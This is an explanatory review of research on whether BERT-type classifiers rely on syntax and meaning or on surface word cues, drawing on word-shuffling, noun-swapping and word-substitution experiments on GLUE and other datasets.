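# Do pretrained language models such as BERT understand syntax and semantics, or exploit surface cues, in text classification?

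## How BERT-type classifiers are built and what the question asks

Text classification means giving a text one label from a fixed list. A film review is positive or negative; a message to a bank's chatbot concerns a balance, a transfer or a lost card. For several years after 2018, developers usually built such classifiers by taking BERT, a neural network that Google researchers had trained on about 3.3 billion words of English, and adapting it with labelled examples of the task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set new records on eleven language tasks with this method. Less than a year later a similar model, RoBERTa, became the first system to outscore a human baseline on GLUE, a benchmark of nine English language tasks. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, counted thirteen more systems that had since done so.

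Scores at that level suggest that the models understand what they classify. But many of them give the same label after the words are scrambled, which is odd for a system that works out what a sentence means. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the scores reflect a grasp of grammar and meaning or an ability to spot words that tend to go with a label.

The debate now extends to models newer than the original BERT. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) reported that encoders (models of the BERT type, which turn a text into vectors instead of continuing it) remained common in search and classification, and that many of these systems still ran on the original BERT. They introduced ModernBERT, an updated encoder pretrained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (November 2026)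 asked much the same question about eight large language models, with BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT included for reference.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining needs no labels. BERT's training program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random, and the network has to predict the originals from the words on both sides. Devlin and colleagues give the example "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" as the chosen word. The program replaces the chosen word with a blank marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. Since the network gets no signal about which visible words are original, it has to form a representation of every word in its context.

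BERT was also pretrained on a second task, deciding whether two passages had followed each other in the source text. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, dropped this task without losing accuracy, trained for longer on about ten times as much text, and chose new words to blank out each time a passage was repeated. RoBERTa scored 88.5 on GLUE, compared with 80.5 for BERT. Both models learned mainly by filling in blanks, so filling in blanks probably accounts for most of what pretraining contributes.

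Turning the pretrained network into a classifier takes very little extra machinery. Every input begins with a special token that stands for no word, and layer by layer the network mixes information from the rest of the text into that token's vector. Call the final vector C; in the smaller of the two BERT models it has 768 numbers. A new classification layer holds a table of weights W, with one row per label, and computes

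p = softmax(CWᵀ)

which gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a task with two labels W has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, beside the 110 million that come from pretraining.

Fine-tuning then runs the labelled examples through the whole network (three times in BERT's GLUE experiments) and adjusts every weight, both the pretrained ones and those in the newly added classifier, to make the correct labels more probable. The training objective depends only on the probability the model gives the correct label, not on how the model arrives at it. If the word "thrilling" is enough to identify a good review, the model may well learn to rely on that word.

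The alternative is to train a network from scratch, starting with random weights and using only the task's labelled examples. *ShufText* (Taware, Varat and colleagues, 2021) compares BERT with two classifiers built this way. One is a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same detectors to each short run of neighbouring words. The other is an LSTM, which reads the words one at a time and keeps a running summary. On one of the paper's datasets, any English such a network learns comes from 5,452 short questions.

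Many systems are only partly pretrained. The LSTM baselines in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) start from GloVe, which gives each word a pretrained vector based on the words that appear near it in a huge sample of web text. The part of the model that combines these vectors starts untrained.

### Where word order enters

A CNN processes neighbouring words together and an LSTM processes words in sequence, so both take word order into account by construction. A transformer, the type of network behind BERT, takes in all the tokens at once. In each layer, it replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum of all the tokens' vectors. The weights depend on how well pairs of vectors match, regardless of the tokens' positions. Since the order of the terms doesn't change a sum, BERT would compute the same C for a sentence and any rearrangement of it unless it had additional information about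 position.

The further help is a vector for each place in the input. For the word in place i, BERT adds up three vectors:

input(i) = token(i) + segment(i) + position(i)

The token embedding depends on the word, and the segment embedding marks whether the word belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. The position embedding depends only on the word's position in the input, and BERT learns one for each position during pretraining. "Dog" as the second word therefore enters the network as a different vector from "dog" as the fifth, and later layers can use the difference. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that position embeddings are the only source of order information in BERT and RoBERTa, and that without them the models resemble very large bags of words. A bag of words represents a text only by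 which words it contains and how often.

ModernBERT instead encodes position with rotary embeddings, which rotate each token's vectors by an angle that depends on its position, so that the match between two tokens reflects how far apart they are. Both designs give the network information about word order, but whether a fine-tuned classifier uses it is an empirical question.

### The tasks

Wang and colleagues built GLUE from nine existing datasets, and a system's overall score is its average across them. Four of these datasets are the most relevant to this question, along with two from outside GLUE.

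SST-2 asks for the sentiment of a sentence from a film review. "The film's performances are thrilling" is positive.

The task in TREC-6 is to classify questions by the type of answer they call for: an abbreviation, a description, an entity, a human being, a location or a numeric value. "When did Hawaii become a state" belongs to the numeric class, which includes dates.

QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" counts as a duplicate of another user's question about the same danger. Few pairs in QQP share nearly all their words, and most of those that do are paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, therefore made a dataset of pairs with almost the same words but often different meanings. "Can a bad person become good?" is not a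 paraphrase of "Can a good person become bad?", and a request for flights from New York to Florida is not a paraphrase of one for flights from Florida to New York.

CoLA tests grammatical acceptability. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected 10,657 sentences from the linguistics literature, where the original writers had marked which ones a native speaker would accept. For example, "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is acceptable, but "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" is not.

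MNLI is the largest of the natural language inference (NLI) datasets in GLUE. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The distinctions can be fine, as in a pair from a diagnostic set that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand in the same format. The premise "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not entail "I have never seen a hummingbird", so the label is neutral, but swapping the two sentences changes the label to entailment. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, drew MNLI's 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. The premises are existing text, and a crowd worker wrote each hypothesis, with its label, in response to the premise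 (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017).

The table gives the size of each dataset and the accuracy a system could reach without looking at the text. The figures for the GLUE tasks come from Wang and colleagues, except the share of acceptable sentences in CoLA, which comes from Warstadt and colleagues. The PAWS figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the TREC-6 figures from Taware and colleagues.

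| Dataset | Decision | Labels | Training examples | Accuracy without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive or negative review? | 2 | 67,000 | 50% |
| TREC-6 | Which kind of answer? | 6 | 5,452 | 17% |
| QQP | Same question? | 2 | 364,000 | 63% |
| PAWS (Quora part) | Paraphrase? | 2 | 11,988 | 69% |
| CoLA | Acceptable sentence? | 2 | 8,500 | 70% |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral? | 3 | 393,000 | 33% |
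| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | 2 | 105,000 | 50% |
| RTE | Does the second text follow? | 2 | 2,500 | 50% |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 2 | 3,700 | 68% |
| WNLI | Does the sentence follow once a noun replaces the pronoun? | 2 | 634 | 65% |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | none (a score) | 7,000 | does not apply |

With k equally common labels, random guessing is right 1/k of the time, so the chance level is a half for two labels, a third for MNLI and a sixth for TREC-6. When one label is more common than the others, always giving that label does better than 1/k, which is why the table puts the baselines for QQP and CoLA well above 50%. An accuracy of 60% is 27 points above chance on MNLI and 10 points above it on SST-2, but on CoLA it is lower than the accuracy of answering "acceptable" every time. Researchers therefore usually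 score CoLA by the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 (papers often multiply it by 100) and on which uninformed guessing scores zero.

High CoLA scores also need careful interpretation. When Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics PhD students judge 200 of the sentences, the students agreed with the published labels 86% of the time on average. A classifier with perfect accuracy would therefore match some labels that reflect scanning errors or particular speakers' dialects.

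### Syntax, semantics and surface cues

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words the same number of times, so a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, must give them the same label.

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differ in syntax, the structure by which words combine into a sentence. In a plain English statement, the noun before the verb is the subject and the noun after it is the object. Semantics is what a sentence means, here who bit whom, and what follows from that meaning. Only the first sentence implies that the man has a wound. A reader who understands the pair reacts to word order but also recognises that "the man was bitten by the dog" reports the same event as "the dog bit the man", even though the nouns have changed places.

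A surface cue is a feature that lets a classifier predict a label in a dataset without understanding the sentence. It can be a keyword, a short run of words (an n-gram), or the number of words that two sentences share. In MNLI, it can be a negation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis cite earlier findings that words such as "not" in the hypothesis strongly predict contradiction, whatever the premise. Taware and colleagues give examples of cues causing errors. A typical sentiment classifier would call "I am reading the book Happy Days" positive, and a banking chatbot that receives "What about my mental balance?" may offer to show the customer's account.

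Surface cues and meaning are less separate than they appear in these cases. A classifier that associates "thrilling" with praise has already captured part of the word's meaning. The dispute is about whether such classifiers also capture the meaning of words in combination.

On one view, pretrained models learn grammar and meaning from pretraining and bring both to the task. The reasoning is that a model cannot fill blanks in billions of words of varied text without learning which verb forms fit which subjects and who is likely to have done what to whom. Results on CoLA are the obvious evidence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a classifier that averages GloVe vectors, and so ignores word order, scored 0 on the Matthews scale (times 100). The best result before pretrained transformers was 35, and Devlin and colleagues reached 60.5 with the larger BERT after fine-tuning on only 8,500 sentences.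 That improvement is hard to explain unless the model learned grammar in pretraining.

The rival view is that these models learn word statistics that happen to predict the labels. The same average of GloVe vectors gets 80% of SST-2 right, so a system with no access to word order can do most of that task. BERT's 94.9% could reflect better word statistics. If pretraining has placed "gripping" close to "thrilling", a cue learned from one word carries over to the other, which raises the score without any use of sentence structure. Pham and colleagues conclude that most models fine-tuned on GLUE behave much like bags of words, and that GLUE does not necessarily require syntactic information. They make an exception for CoLA.

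Both views could be partly right. A pretrained network may encode a good deal of grammar while the classifier made from it ignores most of that grammar, because fine-tuning rewards only correct labels and surface cues were enough to predict them. Pham and colleagues raise this possibility. Earlier work had found word-order information in BERT's first three layers, but that finding does not show whether a fine-tuned classifier uses it.

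In the basic shuffle test, a researcher takes the test sentences that a classifier labels correctly, shuffles the words in each, and counts how often the classifier still gives the original label. In Taware and colleagues' version, "When did Hawaii become a state" becomes "Hawaii state a When did become", and the expected answer is still a numeric value.

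## Pretrained classifiers compared with classifiers trained from scratch on shuffled text

Taware and colleagues ran this test on four classifiers, using the film-review sentences of SST-2 and the questions of TREC-6. They trained a CNN and an LSTM from scratch. The other two, BERT-large and ULMFiT, were pretrained. BERT-large is the larger of the original BERT models, and ULMFiT is itself an LSTM. Howard and Ruder introduced ULMFiT in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018). They first trained a three-layer LSTM to predict words in 103 million words of Wikipedia, then continued this training on text from the target task, and trained the classifier last.

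The test needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs. Taware and colleagues trained each classifier only on ordinary sentences. They counted how many shuffled sentences kept their label and recorded the median probability the classifier gave to its answers.

| Classifier | Starting point | Same label after shuffling, SST-2 | Same label after shuffling, TREC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | random weights | 93.3% | 85.8% |
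| LSTM | random weights | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| ULMFiT | pretrained | 83.4% | 71.2% |
| BERT-large | pretrained | 83.0% | 66.5% |

The median probability on shuffled text mostly stayed above 0.85, about the confidence one would want from the classifiers on ordinary English. Taware and colleagues conclude that all of these systems rely too heavily on important words. These probabilities are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because a classifier has to divide its probability among the labels it was given, and neither dataset has a label for text that is not a sentence.

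The SST-2 and TREC-6 columns are also hard to compare directly, because a classifier that answered at random would keep the original label half the time on SST-2 and about a sixth of the time on TREC-6. On a scale where random answers score 0 and perfect stability scores 100, BERT scores 66 on SST-2 and 60 on TREC-6, ULMFiT scores 67 and 65, and the two classifiers trained from scratch score between 83 and 93. So most of BERT's apparent drop between the datasets comes from the different number of labels. On both datasets, the pretrained classifiers still score lower than the ones trained from scratch.

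### Counting the sentences each classifier got right

The same-label rate does not show how many sentences a classifier labeled correctly before shuffling. Multiplying the rate by accuracy on the ordinary test set gives the share of all test sentences that the classifier labels correctly both before and after shuffling. Taware and colleagues do not report this share.

On SST-2, BERT labelled about 92.5% of the ordinary sentences correctly and kept 83.0% of those, which comes to 76.8% of the test set. The CNN labelled about 79.5% correctly and kept 93.3% of them, which comes to 74.1%. BERT looked ten points more fragile than the CNN, yet it gets slightly more sentences right under both conditions. (Both products slightly understate accuracy on the shuffled text, since some sentences that a classifier first got wrong will come out right after shuffling. If wrong answers flip as often as right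 ones, the figures rise to about 78% and 75.5%.)

One natural interpretation is that BERT correctly classifies roughly the same keyword-driven reviews as the CNN, plus about 13% of the test set where keywords are not enough, and that shuffling makes it misclassify most of these extra reviews. The totals are consistent with this but don't prove it, because they don't show which predictions changed.

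TREC-6 shows the opposite result, with BERT far behind the LSTM on shuffled input. BERT classified about 95% of the ordinary questions correctly, and 63.2% correctly in both ordinary and shuffled form. The LSTM scored about 82.6% and 77.8%. A likely reason is that word order matters for some questions. "What city is the actor from?" asks for a location and "What actor is from the city?" asks for a person, but they contain the same six words. A classifier that has learned to use the noun after "what" will go wrong when shuffling moves that noun, while one that only registers "city" and "actor" will be unaffected. If so, BERT's lower score is a sign that it was using more of the sentence.

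The comparison also depends on how good the baselines were. The simple CNN in Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), which started from random word vectors, scored 82.7% on SST-2 and 91.2% on TREC, while Taware and colleagues' CNN scored 79.5% and 84.8%. If Kim's network had kept its labels at the same 93.3% rate, it would have been right both before and after shuffling on about 77% of SST-2, level with BERT. Better training of the CNN could therefore erase BERT's small lead on shuffled reviews, but not its ten-point lead on ordinary reviews.

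### Adding shuffled sentences to the training data

The classifiers had no label for garbled text, so Taware and colleagues added shuffled sentences to the training set as a separate class and trained the classifiers again. On SST-2, BERT then correctly classified 98.0% of the shuffled sentences, while the LSTM correctly classified 33.1%, about the same as random guessing among three labels.

BERT, then, can easily tell shuffled text from English once training rewards it. This supports the possibility Pham and colleagues raised that a network can carry information about word order that the finished classifier doesn't use. The LSTM also had access to word order, but it could learn what normal English looks like only from the review data, while BERT had already learned this from billions of words.

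Detecting shuffled text does not show that BERT understands the sentences it accepts. A classifier can detect shuffling just by learning which words usually appear next to each other, since a sequence such as "state a When" is unlikely in normal English. It could accept "the man bit the dog" as normal English without representing who bit whom. Adding a class for shuffled text also does not train the classifier to use word order more when it labels well-formed reviews, because the new class rewards using word order only for telling shuffled text from normal text.

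In the other experiment, Taware and colleagues added ordinary sentences from outside the task's domain to see whether exposure to more varied text would make the classifiers react to shuffling. They found no real effect. This fits the SST-2 results, which changed little, but it fits the TREC-6 results less well. There, the LSTM's same-label rate fell from 94.2% to 72.6% and BERT's rose from 66.5% to 86.6%, reversing their order. It is hard to see why a few unrelated sentences would make an LSTM more sensitive to word order and BERT less sensitive.

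Chance in training may be part of the explanation. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and picked the best result. TREC-6 is very small. By Kim's count, its standard test set has 500 questions, which puts the sampling error on BERT's 66.5% at roughly four points either way. That is far too small to explain a twenty-point swing, but variation between training runs adds to it. The TREC-6 column probably shows the direction of the difference and not much more.

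### Separating pretraining from size and architecture

The experiment compares two small networks trained from scratch with two pretrained ones, but they differ in more than pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* reports that BERT-large has 340 million parameters, of which only the 2,048 in the final layer start from random values. The total is about 62,000 parameters for every training question in TREC-6. BERT is also the only transformer of the four. Its greater sensitivity to shuffling could come from its size or from the way transformers handle position, and Taware and colleagues' results can't rule this out because they trained no transformer from scratch.

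ULMFiT is a partial control because it is an LSTM, like one of the classifiers trained from scratch, and pretrained, like BERT. ULMFiT and BERT are within half a point of each other on SST-2 and five points apart on TREC-6, where the LSTM trained from scratch is more than twenty points away from both. This suggests that pretraining explains the difference. The comparison is not clean, though, because ULMFiT is a different and more heavily engineered LSTM, and its classifier combines the network's last state with the average and maximum over all positions. Howard and Ruder chose that design because they reasoned that the signal in a classification task is often in a few words that could be anywhere in the document, which is close to assuming that keywords matter most.

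A poster by Ruder and Howard compares ULMFiT's accuracy on ordinary text with and without pretraining. Pretraining cut validation error from 10.67% to 5.69% on TREC-6, but only from 5.52% to 5.38% on AG News, a much larger news dataset. Pretraining helps most when labelled examples are scarce, and both of Taware and colleagues' datasets are fairly small.

Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, added a control that earlier shuffling experiments had lacked, a model without pretraining. They trained a RoBERTa-base architecture from scratch on each GLUE task except WNLI, and fine-tuned the pretrained RoBERTa on the same tasks. All their models had between 100 and 130 million parameters, and they averaged results over five random seeds. The models trained from scratch got up to 50 passes through the data, while the pretrained models got at most five.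 After training the models on normal text, they tested them on validation sets with the words or word pieces rearranged in many different ways.

No rearrangement of whole words or word pieces had any effect on the transformer trained from scratch. It was a bag of words. As a check, Clouâtre and colleagues froze its position embeddings at zero, so that the network could not know where any word stood, and its scores moved by about two points in either direction. The same operation hurt the pretrained model badly. Their explanation is that learning to use position embeddings takes far more text than a single task contains. (*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) also has a randomly initialised RoBERTa among its comparisons.)

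A large transformer without pretraining would therefore almost certainly have ranked at the top of Taware and colleagues' table, with a same-label rate near 100%. Pretraining, rather than size or architecture, makes a transformer sensitive to word order, at least with this much data. Stability under shuffling is also a poor sign of a classifier's quality, because the scores of a classifier that already performs badly have little room to fall. On RTE, the transformer without pretraining stayed at chance however Clouâtre and colleagues rearranged the words, and on CoLA and MRPC its scores were extremely low.

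Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, had already measured how much accuracy such a network gives up. They trained BERT-base on GLUE tasks twice, starting once from random weights and once from the pretrained ones:

| Task | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| MNLI | 61.0% | 78.6% |
| QQP | 63.2% | 78.6% |
| MRPC | 68.3% | 82.3% |
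| RTE | 52.7% | 64.6% |
| QNLI | 49.5% | 84.4% |

On the last four tasks, the network trained from random weights does no better than a program that always gives the same answer. On SST-2 it reaches 80%, the same as an average of GloVe word vectors. Both copies were trained for only three passes through the data, which is very little for a network starting from random weights, so these gaps exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. But Clouâtre and colleagues trained for longer, and their transformer without pretraining also failed on three of the smaller tasks.

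### Replacing every word with another word

Wu, Liu and Potts (2022), in *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, kept the word order of every sentence but replaced each word with a different one, whereas shuffling keeps the words and changes their order. They used the same substitutions throughout a dataset, in both training and test sentences. For example, "The worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark".

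In the main version, a word and its replacement had similar frequency in the dataset and split into the same number of BERT tokens. In another version the pairing was random, and the same review became "kitsch theatrically tranquil andys loaf shorty lauper". Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of BERT-base on ordinary English and another on the coded text, and tested each on new sentences of the same kind. The second copy could therefore learn from labelled examples how the coded words related to the task, but it could not use the meanings it had learned in pretraining, because "engaging" now stood where "worst" had been.

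They compared BERT with an LSTM that started from GloVe vectors and with a bag-of-words classifier. Four of the six tasks were text classification: SST-3 (film reviews with a neutral class added), SNLI (an earlier inference dataset with 550,000 training pairs), QNLI and MRPC. The other two were sequence labelling, where the system labels every word with its part of speech (EN-EWT) or marks the names of people, places and organisations (CoNLL-2003). The table gives scores out of 100. These are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, for SST-3 and CoNLL-2003, and accuracy for the other tasks.

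| Task | BERT, English | BERT, coded (similar frequency) | BERT, coded (random pairs) | LSTM, English | Bag of words, English | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-3 | 71 | 65 | 64 | 62 | 59 | 33 |
| SNLI | 91 | 84 | 82 | 78 | 66 | 33 |
| QNLI | 91 | 82 | 79 | 68 | 62 | 50 |
| MRPC | 86 | 82 | 78 | 72 | 70 | 50 |
| EN-EWT | 97 | 86 | 81 | 85 | 65 | 9 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 95 | 74 | 72 | 75 | 28 | 2 |

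On all four classification tasks, BERT trained and tested on coded text beat the LSTM trained and tested on real English. On QNLI it won by 14 points. (On MRPC the baselines are weaker than they look, since answering "paraphrase" every time already scores 68.)

Wu and colleagues then checked for obvious artefacts. The code might have changed little if it paired words with similar meanings, such as "good" and "great". To test this, they ran the bag-of-words classifier, which was trained on English, on the coded sentences, and its scores fell sharply. Word frequency mattered a little, since the random pairing lowered BERT's scores on the classification tasks by one to five points.

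Fine-tuning did not teach BERT to decode the text back into English. It could have done so by moving the vector of each coded word towards that of the word it replaced, but a comparison of the two vectors before and after fine-tuning showed almost no movement. A probe trained to recover the original word from the network's internal representation of its replacement also had very little success in any layer.

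### Where the benefit came from

The most informative control was a BERT with random starting weights, trained on the same coded text. If it had matched the pretrained BERT, the scores above would only show that a big network can learn a new vocabulary from labelled examples. On the classification tasks, it scored lower than the pretrained BERT at every depth Wu and colleagues tried, from one layer up, and the gap widened as they added layers. They made a fair effort to train it, running up to 500 passes through the data, or 5,000 on the tiny MRPC, according to the appendix of the 2021 preprint. However, they chose the best of seven learning rates for the pretrained BERT and used a single fixed rate for the one with random starting weights, so the gap may somewhat overstate the benefit of pretraining.

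BERT's retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives when the text is coded, was 88% on parts of speech and 77% on names, about the same as on SNLI (88%) and QNLI (78%). But on the two labelling tasks, unlike on SNLI and QNLI, a network with no pretraining did about as well as BERT when given the same coded text. On the labelling tasks, then, the pretrained BERT was mostly relearning the task from its examples.

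Wu and colleagues suggest that labelling individual words depends more on knowing which word each one is than classifying whole sentences does. That seems right, and the code probably also misleads a pretrained network. The network has learned to treat "the" as an article, but in the coded SNLI sentences "the" stands for "is". To label parts of speech, it has to unlearn such associations for every common word, which a network with random weights doesn't have to do. A classifier that gives one label to a whole sentence can work without identifying every word.

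Even when every word has the wrong meaning, part of what pretraining contributes to classification is likely the ability to compare the two texts of a pair. The code always gives a word the same replacement, so words shared by both texts stay shared. In one of the preprint's examples, a pair from MRPC, both news sentences contain "pending an appeal", which becomes "needs 1 economy" in each. In another, a QNLI question about "woodwind instruments" and the sentence meant to answer it both end up containing "confessor witnesses". If a pretrained network can already find the same token in two places, wherever it stands, it can do so in gibberish, and word overlap is a strong cue for paraphrase and for whether a sentence answers a question. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it cannot account for the result on SST-3, where each input is a single sentence and the coded BERT still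 beat every baseline on English.

They suggest that pretraining might also give the network useful expectations about how words are distributed, or layers that are good at compressing a sentence into a few numbers. They found that freezing BERT's weights and training only the final classifier greatly reduced accuracy on three of the four tasks, so the benefit does not come from representations that a classifier can use without further training. The pretrained weights seem instead to be a good starting point for learning. GloVe vectors gave the LSTM no similar benefit on coded text, where its scores were within a point of those it got starting from random vectors. This makes sense because GloVe supplies word meanings, which the code had invalidated.

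In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), current reasoning models could still extract answers to competition mathematics problems from written reasoning with its words shuffled, but almost never when the words were randomly replaced. A model with pretraining alone tolerated the shuffling equally well. The comparison with Wu and colleagues is loose because the random replacement had no consistent code for a model to learn. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that BERT models trained on text with scrambled spelling stay within about seven points of a normally trained BERT on most GLUE tasks, but on CoLA, the grammar task, they score 0.106 and 0.072, compared with the normal model's already poor 0.195.

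Wu and colleagues argue that if BERT can do well on examples that mean nothing, its good scores on the ordinary versions are doubtful evidence that it understands them. One objection is that a consistent code is not really meaningless, because it preserves word order, repetition and every relation between words. A person with half a million labelled examples might work out a good deal of it, so the BERT trained on coded text may have learned something real about how its language works, if only as far as the task required. The argument is stronger as a claim about what the scores measure. On SNLI, a BERT that had to learn its vocabulary from the training pairs scored 84 and a BERT that already knew English scored 91, so knowing what the words mean in English added about seven points.

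## Shuffled and meaningless inputs across the GLUE tasks

We cannot tell from the two datasets that Taware and colleagues used whether BERT-type classifiers tolerate shuffling in general or only on tasks that a few keywords can solve. Pham and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the test on seven GLUE tasks. For each task, they fine-tuned pretrained twelve-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer.

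They shuffled only one sentence in each example. In SST-2 and CoLA, that sentence is the whole input. In QQP, MRPC and STS-B, they shuffled the first sentence of the pair, in RTE the hypothesis, and in QNLI the question. On these five tasks, the classifier therefore always had one intact text to compare with the shuffled one. The results are averages over ten random shuffles and the three networks.

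Pham and colleagues kept only the examples that a classifier labelled correctly before shuffling. They then randomly dropped examples with the more common label until both labels were equally frequent. The classifier therefore scores 100% on the unshuffled examples, and would score 50% on the shuffled ones if it guessed or gave them all the same label.

Their word-order sensitivity score puts the fall on a fixed scale:

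s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

Here p is the percentage of examples the classifier still labels correctly after the shuffle, and b is the chance level, which is 50 for all the two-label tasks. A score s of 0 means shuffling changed nothing, and 1 means accuracy fell to chance. On SST-2 p is 84.04, so s = 15.96/50 = 0.32. On CoLA p is 50.69, so s = 49.31/50 = 0.99. Retention is 1 − s. The 83.0% that Taware and colleagues reported for BERT-large on SST-2 gives s = 0.34, so two groups with different networks got nearly the same result.

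| Task | Labels kept, words shuffled | Sensitivity s | Labels kept, runs of three words shuffled | Labels kept, two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7% | 0.99 | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE | 75.7% | 0.49 | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| QQP | 83.2% | 0.34 | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 0.32 | 89.4% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | 84.0% | 0.32 | 90.6% | 97.8% |
| QNLI | 89.4% | 0.21 | 95.3% | 94.3% |

On the five tasks other than CoLA, the classifiers kept between 75% and 90% of their correct labels, and their average confidence fell by only about two points. On STS-B, which has similarity scores instead of labels, the correlation between predicted and human scores fell only slightly, from 89.7 to 87.8. The ranking of the tasks is too rough to justify the decimals, because after filtering, RoBERTa was tested on 25,366 examples for QQP but only 144 for RTE and 202 for MRPC.

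Keeping runs of three words together preserved more labels on every task. This fits Clouâtre and colleagues' finding that GLUE scores drop further when a rearrangement breaks up short stretches of text more. Moving whole words around causes little such disruption.

Accuracy on CoLA fell to 50% because the classifiers called nearly all the shuffled sentences unacceptable, and were marked wrong on the half that had been acceptable before shuffling. They were not guessing, and their confidence was slightly higher than on ordinary sentences. In a test of grammar, calling a shuffled sentence unacceptable is the correct response.

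Four of the other tasks also let a classifier reject a shuffled input, by answering "not duplicate", "not equivalent" or "not entailment". A system that rejected every shuffled pair would score 50%, as on CoLA, so we can calculate how often the classifiers must have failed to reject. On QQP they kept 83.2% of labels across equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates. Even if they kept every "not duplicate" label, they must have kept at least 66% of the "duplicate" labels, since (100 + 66.4)/2 = 83.2. The same calculation gives at least 51% on RTE, 68% on MRPC and 79% on QNLI. These minimum shares equal 1 − s, which gives the score a more concrete meaning than distance from chance.

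Pham and colleagues also calculate that a classifier can predict at least 65% of all labels on these five tasks with one sentence shuffled, because the classifiers get about 86% of ordinary examples right and at least 75% of those answers stay the same after shuffling. That is a modest result, since guessing would get about half the labels right.

### Whether a classifier should change its answer

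An SST-2 classifier has no label for rejecting an input, so it must label even "the film thrilling performances are 's" positive or negative. "Positive" is the sensible answer, and RoBERTa gives it with a probability of 1.00. Shuffling clearly leaves some evidence about the label on SST-2, because an average of GloVe vectors, which ignores word order, gets 80% of the labels right. A careful reader who had to choose would keep most of the labels too. Pham and colleagues hold that a system that understands language should fall to chance when it cannot reject a shuffled input, but that would be right if shuffling removed all the evidence about the label. The score of 0.32 is therefore weak evidence about comprehension, though it does show that most of these reviews contain words that reveal the sentiment.

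Even on tasks where an input can be rejected, a reader can often put a scrambled sentence back together. "Marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" has only one sensible reconstruction, and someone who found it would be right to call the question a duplicate. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) examined this possibility in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* Word order is redundant in "The cat is chasing two balls", because the singular verb and the fact that balls do not chase things show what is chasing what, but in "Sam beats John" only the order shows who beats whom.

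They trained a language model called T5 to restore scrambled sentences, using 600,000 scrambled versions of sentences from Wikipedia. On new sentences it recovered the original order 95% of the time when other cues fixed who did what, and 51% of the time when nothing but order did, which is what guessing between two candidates would give. For each test sentence they then computed

pmi(s; t) = log₂ [ q(s | t) / p(s) ]

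where q(s | t) is the probability that the restoring model gives to the original sentence s when it sees the scrambled version t, and p(s) is the probability of s without that help. A high value means that the jumbled words nearly determine the sentence.

RoBERTa kept its label after scrambling more often on sentences whose original order was easier to restore. On RTE, its answers before and after scrambling agreed at close to the chance rate for the sentences that were hardest to restore. On SST-2 and MRPC, ease of restoration made almost no difference. A good part of the stability on some tasks may therefore come from sentences whose word order was redundant. The statistical support is weaker than the paper's wording suggests, since the interval around the overall effect (1.87) runs from −0.09 to 3.67, which just includes zero. A sentence that is easy to restore may also be one whose content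 words are enough to determine the label.

Pham and colleagues point to a parallel with people. Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, scanned readers' brains and found that the language regions responded as strongly to sentences with up to five swaps of nearby words as to intact ones. But when the scrambling separated words that belong together, the response was as low as for a list of unconnected words. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* offers the explanation that readers can rebuild the syntax of a lightly scrambled sentence but not a heavily scrambled one. A random shuffle of a whole sentence is probably closer to heavy scrambling, so the parallel is a weaker defence of the classifiers than it first seems.

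Swapping two nouns avoids most of this difficulty, because the sentence stays grammatical and there is little to restore. When "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" becomes "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", RoBERTa still classifies a passage about Phillips running the Apollo programme as containing the answer, with a probability of 0.99. On MRPC, the three classifiers kept 96.5% of their labels after such swaps, so they still classified at least 93% of the paraphrases as paraphrases.

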